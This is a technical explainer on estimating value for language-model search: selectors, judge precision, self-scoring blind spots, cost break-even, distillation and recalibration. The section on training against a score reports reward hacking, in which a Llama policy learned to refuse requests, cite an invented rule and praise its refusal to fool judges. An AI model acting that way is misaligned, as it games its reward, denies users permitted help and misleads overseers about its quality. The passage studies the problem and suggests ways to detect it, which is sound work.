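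A selector only slightly better than chance can help, because small advantages add up over many decisions. Suppose a run has twenty decisions, and at each decision half of the possible actions raise the chance of success by 0.05 while the other half lower it by 0.05. The selector compares two random candidates and, when one is better, picks it 60% of the time. It then takes a good action 55% of the time, for an average advantage of 0.05 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.005 per decision. Over twenty decisions, the chance of success rises by 0.10, for example from 50% to 60%.

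A selector with high accuracy can also fail the condition if its few mistakes are large enough. If it gains 0.01 in 95% of states but loses 0.30 in the other 5%, its average advantage is −0.0055. A judge that usually chooses sensibly but rejects the one unusual step a problem needs could have this pattern.

This is consistent with the 90% figure because the two results use different baselines. Bhandari and colleagues compare selection with the policy alone, whereas Chen and colleagues compare tree search with re-ranking, which already benefits from the same scorer. A selector can easily improve on the policy alone without being accurate enough for tree search to beat re-ranking.

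To check the condition, a developer needs states from runs that use the selector, because the selector may lead the policy into situations it rarely reaches alone. The developer can then sample these states and estimate the average advantage by comparing rollouts after the selected action with rollouts after randomly chosen candidates.

### Choosing every action with a stronger model

The experiments measured success rates rather than advantages. Bhandari and colleagues ran two open models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, four times each. At every turn, either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, neither trained to select actions, received all the candidate actions in one list and picked one. The success rates below are averages over the two selectors, and the last column includes output from both the policy and the selector.

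| Policy | Candidates | Tasks completed | Turns | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1× |
| | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9× |
| | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3× |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1× |
| | 4 | 52.8% | 40 | 5.2–5.7× |
| | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7× |

Bhandari and colleagues report an improvement of 5–10%. Averaged over the selectors, the improvement is 3.4 to 7.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about three points if the attempts are independent. For the larger policy, eight candidates were no better than four. The selectors favoured actions that edited files or ran tests over those that only read files, and runs took 40% to 50% fewer turns.

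Both selectors complete more than 80% of these tasks when they act as the agent, so they were stronger than either policy. Anyone who can run such a model at every turn should first test it as the policy. Bhandari and colleagues didn't try a weaker selector, but Kang and colleagues did. Extra candidates help little if the selector can't pick out the good ones. TMAX-9B gained nothing from choosing among four of its own candidates (49.3% of runs completed) and almost nothing from choosing among eight, whereas with GPT-5.6 Sol as the selector, four candidates were enough to reach 64.6%.

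### The winner looks better than it is

Picking the highest score also favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose ten states all have a value of 0.5, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The largest of ten such errors is 1.54σ on average. With σ = 0.1, the winner scores about 0.65 although it is no better than the rest. A search that stops when a score reaches 0.65 would stop half the time, since

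1 − P(error < 1.5σ)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50.

If the states do differ, the winner is usually better than average, but by less than the gap between its score and the average score. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the errors have one of 0.2, the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22, and the winner's score is about 0.34 above the average. Only 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²), or a fifth, of that lead is real, so the winner's true value is about 0.07 above average, compared with 0.15 if the scorer were perfect.

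A beam search needs only the ranking of the partial solutions. A search that stops or prunes at a threshold should score the top candidate again and use only the new score, because the highest score tends to be too high. Rescoring removes only the part of this overestimate that came from randomness in the first scoring.

With errors of this kind, adding candidates helps less and less but never lowers accuracy. Accuracy falls only if a few wrong candidates score higher than all the others. If one solution in a hundred is wrong but scores higher than any correct one, the chance that a set contains at least one such solution is 10% for 10 candidates, 63% for 100 and 98% for 400. This could explain why the accuracy of Cobbe and colleagues' critic fell beyond 400 candidates, and why some of Yu and colleagues' searches got worse when the beam was chosen from more candidates.

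### When right answers are rare

On a hard problem, even a good judge can be wrong about most of what it accepts. Take 1,000 candidates, of which 5% are right, and a judge that accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It accepts 45 right candidates and 190 wrong ones, so the share of acceptances that are right, called the *precision*, is

45 / (45 + 190) = 19%.

If half of the candidates were right, the same judge's precision would be 82%. The judge would have to accept no more than about 0.5% of the wrong candidates to reach 90% precision when only 5% of candidates are right.

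A search that stops at the first accepted candidate would be wrong 81% of the time. If the candidates are independent, a beam that keeps five accepted ones has about a 65% chance of including a correct one, compared with 23% for five picked at random.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Nemotron system for olympiad proofs, which accepts a proof and stops searching only if the proof is approved in all sixteen judgments, eight from each of two versions of the model. Accepting proofs with fourteen approvals would have raised the false-accept rate from about 1% to 17%, and the system would have accepted one incorrect proof for each additional correct one. The strict rule also rejects correct proofs. If a correct proof had an independent 95% chance of approval in each judgment, it would receive all sixteen approvals only 44% of the time. The system can tolerate these rejections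 because they only prolong the search, whereas accepting an incorrect proof ends it.

### Models that rank their own answers

Self-PRM is the name that Feng and colleagues give to the self-scoring they tested in *Is PRM Necessary?* With 32 solutions per problem, they obtained:

| Model and competition | Majority vote | Qwen team's 72B PRM | Self-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
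| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| QwQ-32B, CNMO 2024 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, CNMO 2024 | 83.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% |

Self-PRM never did worse than the vote here. Each AIME has 30 problems and the set from CNMO, a Chinese olympiad, appears to have 18, so each gain is only one or two problems. QwQ-32B's gain on CNMO disappeared with 64 solutions.

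Feng and colleagues then counted how many of 64 solutions each model approved on a selection of hard problems. Adding up their counts gives:

| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that were right | 18 of 768 (2%) | 107 of 896 (12%) |
| Right solutions approved | 6 of 18 (33%) | 37 of 107 (35%) |
| Wrong solutions approved | 168 of 750 (22%) | 165 of 789 (21%) |
| Approved solutions that were right | 6 of 174 (3%) | 37 of 202 (18%) |

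Feng and colleagues report precision below 10% on hard problems, which fits QwQ-32B's total but not DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1's precision was higher mainly because more of its solutions were right, since both models approved about a third of the right solutions and a fifth of the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues suggest instead that DeepSeek-R1's self-evaluation is more reliable.

On one CNMO problem, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions, although only three were right. A model that misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it again when it checks the answer. Because of these *shared blind spots*, a judge errs most often on the problems where the policy needs help, and further votes by the same model repeat the errors. On ProcessBench, DeepSeek-R1 judged solutions with 69% accuracy when it couldn't solve the problem itself, against 82% when it could. Difficulty alone may explain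 this result and QwQ-32B's.

A cleaner test is to have the judge score wrong solutions to the same problems from both the policy and an unrelated model. If the judge accepts more of the policy's errors, it shares blind spots with the policy, and a judge from another model family may do better. A critic that starts as a copy of the policy can have the same blind spots, but its labels come from an answer key, so training corrects at least those that recur in the training problems.

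### Training a policy against the score

A search can amplify a scorer's errors only to a limited extent. Picking the best of ten samples once can make a type of output at most ten times as frequent as it was in the policy's own samples. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so a policy can learn to produce almost nothing but outputs that the scorer overrates, which is called *reward hacking*.

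In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of judge under this pressure. The tasks were open-ended requests with no answer key, so a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference judge. It supplied the labels for training smaller Qwen3 judges and later assessed the policies trained against those judges.

| Small judge | Its scores during training | Reference judge's scores |
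|---|---|---|
| Trained, outputs only a score | rose to nearly the maximum | rose, then fell sharply |
| Prompted only, reasons first | rose quickly | improved little |
| Trained on the reference judge's reasoning | rose to nearly the maximum | rose to a high level |

Larger score-only judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

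At least one of the policies behind the apparent success in the last row had learned to deceive both judges. Liu and colleagues found this by reading the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, which refused the request, cited an invented rule against it, and added a note praising the refusal. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

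Accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict how well a judge would work for training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, a 14-billion-parameter score-only judge reached 88 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 86. The policies trained against the score-only judge collapsed when the reference judge scored them, while the Llama policy trained against the reasoning judge scored very highly.

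None of these judges estimated the value of partial solutions, so the results apply to search scores only by analogy. Results in mathematics are milder. Math-Shepherd's critic fell only slightly behind majority voting on MATH after the policy had trained against it, and the frozen critic in *Unlocking the Critic*, with rounded scores, worked as well as an answer checker for providing rewards. Neither study ran a prompted judge under the same training, so they can't show which kind of estimator stays reliable longer.

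The two kinds differ in how a developer can repair them. A developer can retrain a critic on new solutions from the changed policy, marked against an answer key, so that it learns from the outputs it overrated. The quickest repair for a prompted judge is to rewrite the prompt, but Liu and colleagues tried this several times and could not fix the false refusals. For either kind, a developer can keep some problems with known answers out of training and regularly compare scores with actual success on them. If the scores keep rising after success has levelled off, the policy has probably started to exploit the scorer.

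## Cost, combinations and the choice

Training a value function costs money upfront, but each score then costs less than one from a prompted judge. If both guide the search about equally well, the choice depends mainly on how many states the developer expects to score.

### The break-even count

Let F be the one-time cost of sampling, labelling and training, p the cost of scoring a state with a prompt, and c the cost of scoring it with the critic. The critic becomes the cheaper option after

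N = F / (p − c)

states. As an illustration with invented prices, suppose the critic costs $2,000 to train and $0.0001 per score, while five prompted scorings of a state cost $0.01 in total. Then N = 2,000 / 0.0099, or about 200,000 states. If the search scores 70 states per problem, that is about 2,900 problems. At these prices, a developer who needs answers to 500 problems should use a prompt, and a service that handles 3,000 problems a day recovers the training cost in a day.

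The result depends heavily on the price of a prompted score. Reading the probability of a one-word verdict, instead of sampling five written replies, might cut that price to $0.001. The critic would then break even at about 2.2 million states, or 32,000 problems. It therefore makes sense to try a cheaper prompt before training a critic.

The formula assumes that the search is equally accurate with the critic and the judge. In the example, the critic saves $0.69 per problem. If a solved problem is worth $10 and the solve rate is two percentage points lower with the critic, the saving drops to $0.49 and the break-even point rises to about 4,100 problems. If the solve rate is seven points lower, the critic never pays for itself.

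Delay can matter more than money. A search can score all the states at one level in parallel, but it must finish each level before starting the next. If a written verdict takes 20 seconds and the search has ten levels, scoring adds more than three minutes to every problem, however many machines are available. A critic that takes a tenth of a second adds one second. But a critic may take weeks to build and check, while a prompt can be in use the same day.

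The count of problems needed to break even also starts again when a new policy makes the critic outdated. If the policy changes every 90 days and each retraining costs the full $2,000, the search has to run on about 32 problems a day to recover that cost.

Writing the candidates takes compute even when the scorer is trained. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that Tree of Thoughts increased the compute per answer about 100-fold, with no additional training. Choosing among 100 solutions with a trained verifier increased it about 200-fold, presumably because the policy wrote 100 solutions and the verifier read them all. Training the verifier took only about 0.05% of the compute used to train the original model.

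### Training on one step of lookahead

Some methods combine prompting and training. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* introduced self-taught lookahead, which trains a small value model without outcome labels. A state is often easier to judge one step later, so the method uses the later judgement as the training target for the earlier state. For example, a model that has learned the "too big" rule of thumb may label 10, 12 and 12 "impossible". But the step 12 − 10 = 2 leaves 2 and 12, which the same model can easily rate correctly because 2 × 12 = 24.

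At each state s that the search visits, the policy proposes next steps and the current value model V scores the states they lead to. The target is

y(s) = γ max V(s′),

where s′ ranges over those next states and γ is a discount factor. The training text also includes the best step, the state it leads to and the model's reason for scoring that state as it did. The trained model therefore writes out an imagined next step before it gives a score. Each new round uses the latest model's scores as targets but starts training again from the original model.

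For the Game of 24, Mendes and Ritter trained Llama-3.1-8B in four rounds of 25 games each, with GPT-4o as the policy. The training text came to fewer than 29,000 tokens. The resulting model matched or beat prompted GPT-4o as the scorer, both on 48 games from the training rounds and on 48 harder games it hadn't seen. But its success rate on the unseen games fell in the early rounds before recovering, so a developer who stopped after one round might have wrongly abandoned the method. With only 48 games in each set, each success rate has a standard error of up to seven points, so scorers that appear to match could still differ by several points.

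They also tested the method on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy an item that fits a description. One round on 50 tasks produced about 1,500 training examples. The table shows success on 500 other tasks with two policies.

| Scorer | GPT-3.5 policy | GPT-4o policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 26.4% | 25.8% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 35.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 40.6% | 40.8% |
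| Llama-3.1-8B, self-taught lookahead | 36.6% | 40.6% |

Training raised the small model's success by 10 to 15 points. With the GPT-3.5 policy, it was still four points behind GPT-4o, a gap of little more than one standard error. Excluding training, the search cost about a tenth as much as with GPT-4o as the scorer. A second round on WebShop lowered success back to 26.0%, because the second step the model imagined often didn't match what the site did.

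Without outcome labels, training doesn't correct the model when it misjudges a finished solution, and the mistake spreads to earlier states in later rounds. Taking the maximum also favours next states that the model overrates. The method therefore suits problems whose last steps are easy to judge, such as a number game where only two numbers are left by then.

### Training a judge to reason first

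Fine-tuning can also improve a model that writes out its judgement. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained Google's open Gemma models to critique a finished solution and then answer whether it was correct. The score was the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 critiques. For GSM8K, they trained on up to 16 right and 16 wrong solutions to each of about 7,200 problems, or at most about 230,000 outcome labels. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training critiques with a correct solution for reference, and the team removed those that disagreed with the answer checker.

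Choosing among 16 solutions with the tuned 9-billion-parameter verifier raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Tuned Gemma models of all three sizes tested beat prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model. On two word-manipulation tasks, the tuned verifier also beat the same Gemma model used as a prompted judge. A version tuned to answer without a written critique was only about as good as a conventional trained scorer.

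Khalifa and colleagues needed only about 8,000 step labels to train ThinkPRM, a scorer that writes out its checks, because they started from models that already reasoned at length. To make the 1,000 training examples, they had a reasoning model write critiques of solutions from PRM800K and kept only the critiques whose verdict on every step matched the human label. The table compares the same models before and after training on these critiques. The scores measure how well the models decide whether a solution contains an error, averaged over the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, so they aren't comparable with scores for locating the first error.

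| Model | Prompted | Best of three prompts | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 5.2 | – | 76.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 45.3 | – | 73.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B | 70.3 | 77.2 | 86.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 53.1 | 67.2 | 73.2 |

The smallest model gained 71 points from tuning, partly because more than half of its prompted replies were in an unusable format. For the two largest models, the best of three prompts asked for the index of the first wrong step. This prompt reduced the benefit of tuning from 16 points to 9 for one model and from 20 to 6 for the other. A developer should therefore try several prompts before deciding that a model needs training.

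Training the 14-billion-parameter model took only 1.5 hours on one GPU. But the training critiques averaged about 1,000 tokens, so a tuned judge of this kind still writes a lot of text for each score. This makes p − c small in the break-even formula, so the reason to train is to improve accuracy rather than to save compute.

Label quality also mattered. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered critiques only by whether the final verdict matched the outcome, the scorer trained on them guided beam search clearly worse, even with twice as many critiques. Someone with only outcome labels may do better with reinforcement learning, which worked for Fan and colleagues.

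### Distilling a prompted judge

*Distillation* trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the judgements of a larger one, the teacher. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, used it for agents that fix software. They took 500 successful runs by strong agents, sampled alternative actions at each step and carried them out. GPT-5.6, the teacher, then scored the actions using their results, so the labels are its judgements rather than the outcomes themselves. The student, Qwen3.5-4B, learned from 30,000 of these scores to predict an action's result and then rate the action before it is run.

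The student also rates the policy's proposed action to determine whether a comparison is worthwhile. The policy generates alternatives only if this rating is below a threshold, and the student then ranks them. The table gives results for two policies on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Costs are relative to running the same policy without selection.

| Selection | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
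|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00× | 72.6% | 1.00× |
| Policy's model judges every step | 75.3% | 3.35× | 72.7% | 3.99× |
| Untrained student, selected steps | 76.9% | 1.20× | 73.6% | 1.17× |
| Trained student, selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09× | 74.3% | 1.13× |

Most of the benefit came from comparing actions at only a few steps. Training the student added 0.3 and 0.7 points, less than the reported margins of about one point. It more clearly reduced the share of steps that needed alternatives, from 12.6% to 3.4% with MiniMax-M2.7, which saved 11% of the cost of a plain run. If a run costs $0.50, that saves about $0.055 per run, so recovering $2,000 spent on labels and training would take about 36,000 runs.

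Zou and colleagues also give a cost formula that shows why a cheap scorer isn't enough. Suppose four fifths of a plain run's cost is reading and one fifth is writing, and rereading the same text costs a fifth of the normal price. Writing three candidates at every step then costs 0.8 × (1 + 2 × 0.2) + 0.2 × 3 = 1.72 times as much as a plain run. Scoring them with a model as expensive as the policy adds 1.20, for a total of 2.92. Even with a free scorer, the agent would have to finish in 42% fewer steps to break even, and the largest reduction they observed was 19%.

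The student can also screen actions for a stronger judge. On 202 tasks, the system solved 73.3% when MiniMax-M2.7 chose among the candidates each time a trained student flagged an action as doubtful, 72.0% when that student also made the choice, and 68.5% without selection. The margins of error are about three points, so the difference between the first two results is uncertain. In a tree search, a critic could similarly score every state and a prompted model could rescore only those close to the cut-off.

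### Recalibrating prompted scores

A prompted score may rank states well without being close to a probability. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the scores that Kwok and colleagues' verifier, using a recent OpenAI model, gave to 180 finished runs. The runs came from tasks with both successes and failures, yet 139 of the scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55, and a search that pruned below 0.2 would have kept every run.

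*Recalibration* fits a function from raw scores to success rates. The developer scores a few hundred states, runs one rollout from each and records whether it succeeds. Suppose 300 states give these results:

| Raw score | States | Successes | Success rate | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 80 | 32 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
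| 0.52 | 60 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 0.55 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

*Isotonic regression* uses the observed success rates but never lets a higher score map to a lower rate. Here the middle two groups are in the wrong order, so it pools them: 50 successes in 140 states is 0.36. *Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve with two parameters,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·ln(s/(1 − s)) + b)),

where s is the raw score. The best fit in this example has a = 7.5 and b = −0.84. With either method, a threshold of 0.2 now discards the first group, from which only one attempt in ten succeeds.

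Platt scaling is usually the safer choice when there are few labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found it the most robust default for prompted judges, while isotonic regression overfitted when the judges produced few distinct scores. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report that their Platt-scaled scorer of finished answers reached its best quality with about 100 labels.

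Recalibration turns a judgement about reachability or correctness into an estimate of value for the policy, because the labels come from that policy's own rollouts. But it can't improve the ranking, so it doesn't help a beam search. Platt scaling with a > 0 leaves the order unchanged, and isotonic regression can only add ties. Changing the order requires information besides the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) fitted its correction to response length as well as the score, which improved the ranking because judges often favour long responses.

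Recalibration can also bring scores closer together. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three prompted judges were stricter than a panel of doctors. Fitting the judges' scores to 330 of the panel's scores removed the average difference, but it also raised the judges' scores towards the maximum of 5 and narrowed the gaps between them.

A fitted curve also becomes inaccurate when the problems or the policy change. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted theirs on 1,024 labelled answers and froze it. On problems the policy mostly failed, the average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that reward scores drift as a policy improves in training, which makes an earlier fit invalid.

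### A procedure for choosing

1. Collect about 200 states as 100 pairs of siblings, from problems that neither estimator has seen, and run 32 rollouts from each state. This takes 6,400 rollouts and gives each value a standard error of at most 0.09. Choose problems that the policy solves only some of the time. When a reasoning model completed the solutions in *Athena* (2025), rollouts labelled more than 98% of steps "correct", and values that similar can't separate two estimators. If nobody can mark the final answers, outcome labels and rollouts are both unavailable, which leaves prompting. If a program can mark answers even on new problems and solutions are short, plain rollouts may be best. At $0.001 each, eight rollouts cost less than the five prompted scorings in the break-even example, and any rollout that succeeds solves the problem.

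2. Score the states with the best of several prompts and with a pilot critic, trained on perhaps 10,000 solutions. Compare how well they rank siblings, using only pairs whose values differ by at least 0.25. With 70 such pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of five points. A critic that leads by ten points or more is a good reason to train a full version, while a tie favours the prompt because it needs less upkeep. If both are close to 50%, neither can guide the search, and the budget is better spent on rollouts or on whole solutions.

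3. Recalibrate both estimators on separate states, then count false rejections: states with a value above 0.5, say, that fall below the pruning threshold. Even a low rate matters, because a winning path has to survive every level. If the prompted model lacks a fact or a rule, add it to the prompt. If it keeps rejecting the same kinds of state under every wording and the critic doesn't, that favours training. An estimator that ranks well but rejects too much can still guide a beam search without a threshold.

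4. Run the full search with each estimator on the same candidates and budget, and compare both with a vote over whole solutions at equal cost. The pilot can't show whether a better ranking leads to more solved problems. A lead of at least two standard errors should decide between prompting and training. If neither search beats the vote, complete rollouts from the bare problem are the better use of the money.

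5. Put the measured prices into the break-even formula, along with the number of problems expected before the policy next changes. A number well below the break-even point favours prompting, and one several times above it favours training. Near the break-even point, or when the prompted model is accurate but too slow, distillation or a critic that passes close calls to the prompted model may be the better option.

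6. Set a date for the next test, perhaps in three months, and list the events that should bring it forward: a new policy, a new version of the prompted model, harder problems or an unexplained fall in success. A check on 50 states with fresh rollouts is enough to catch a large change. If only the scores are off, recalibrate. If the critic's ranking has worsened, compare the cost of retraining with that of the best prompted model then available. If the prompted model's ranking has worsened, return to the previous version or rewrite the prompt, and repeat the comparison with the critic if neither helps.
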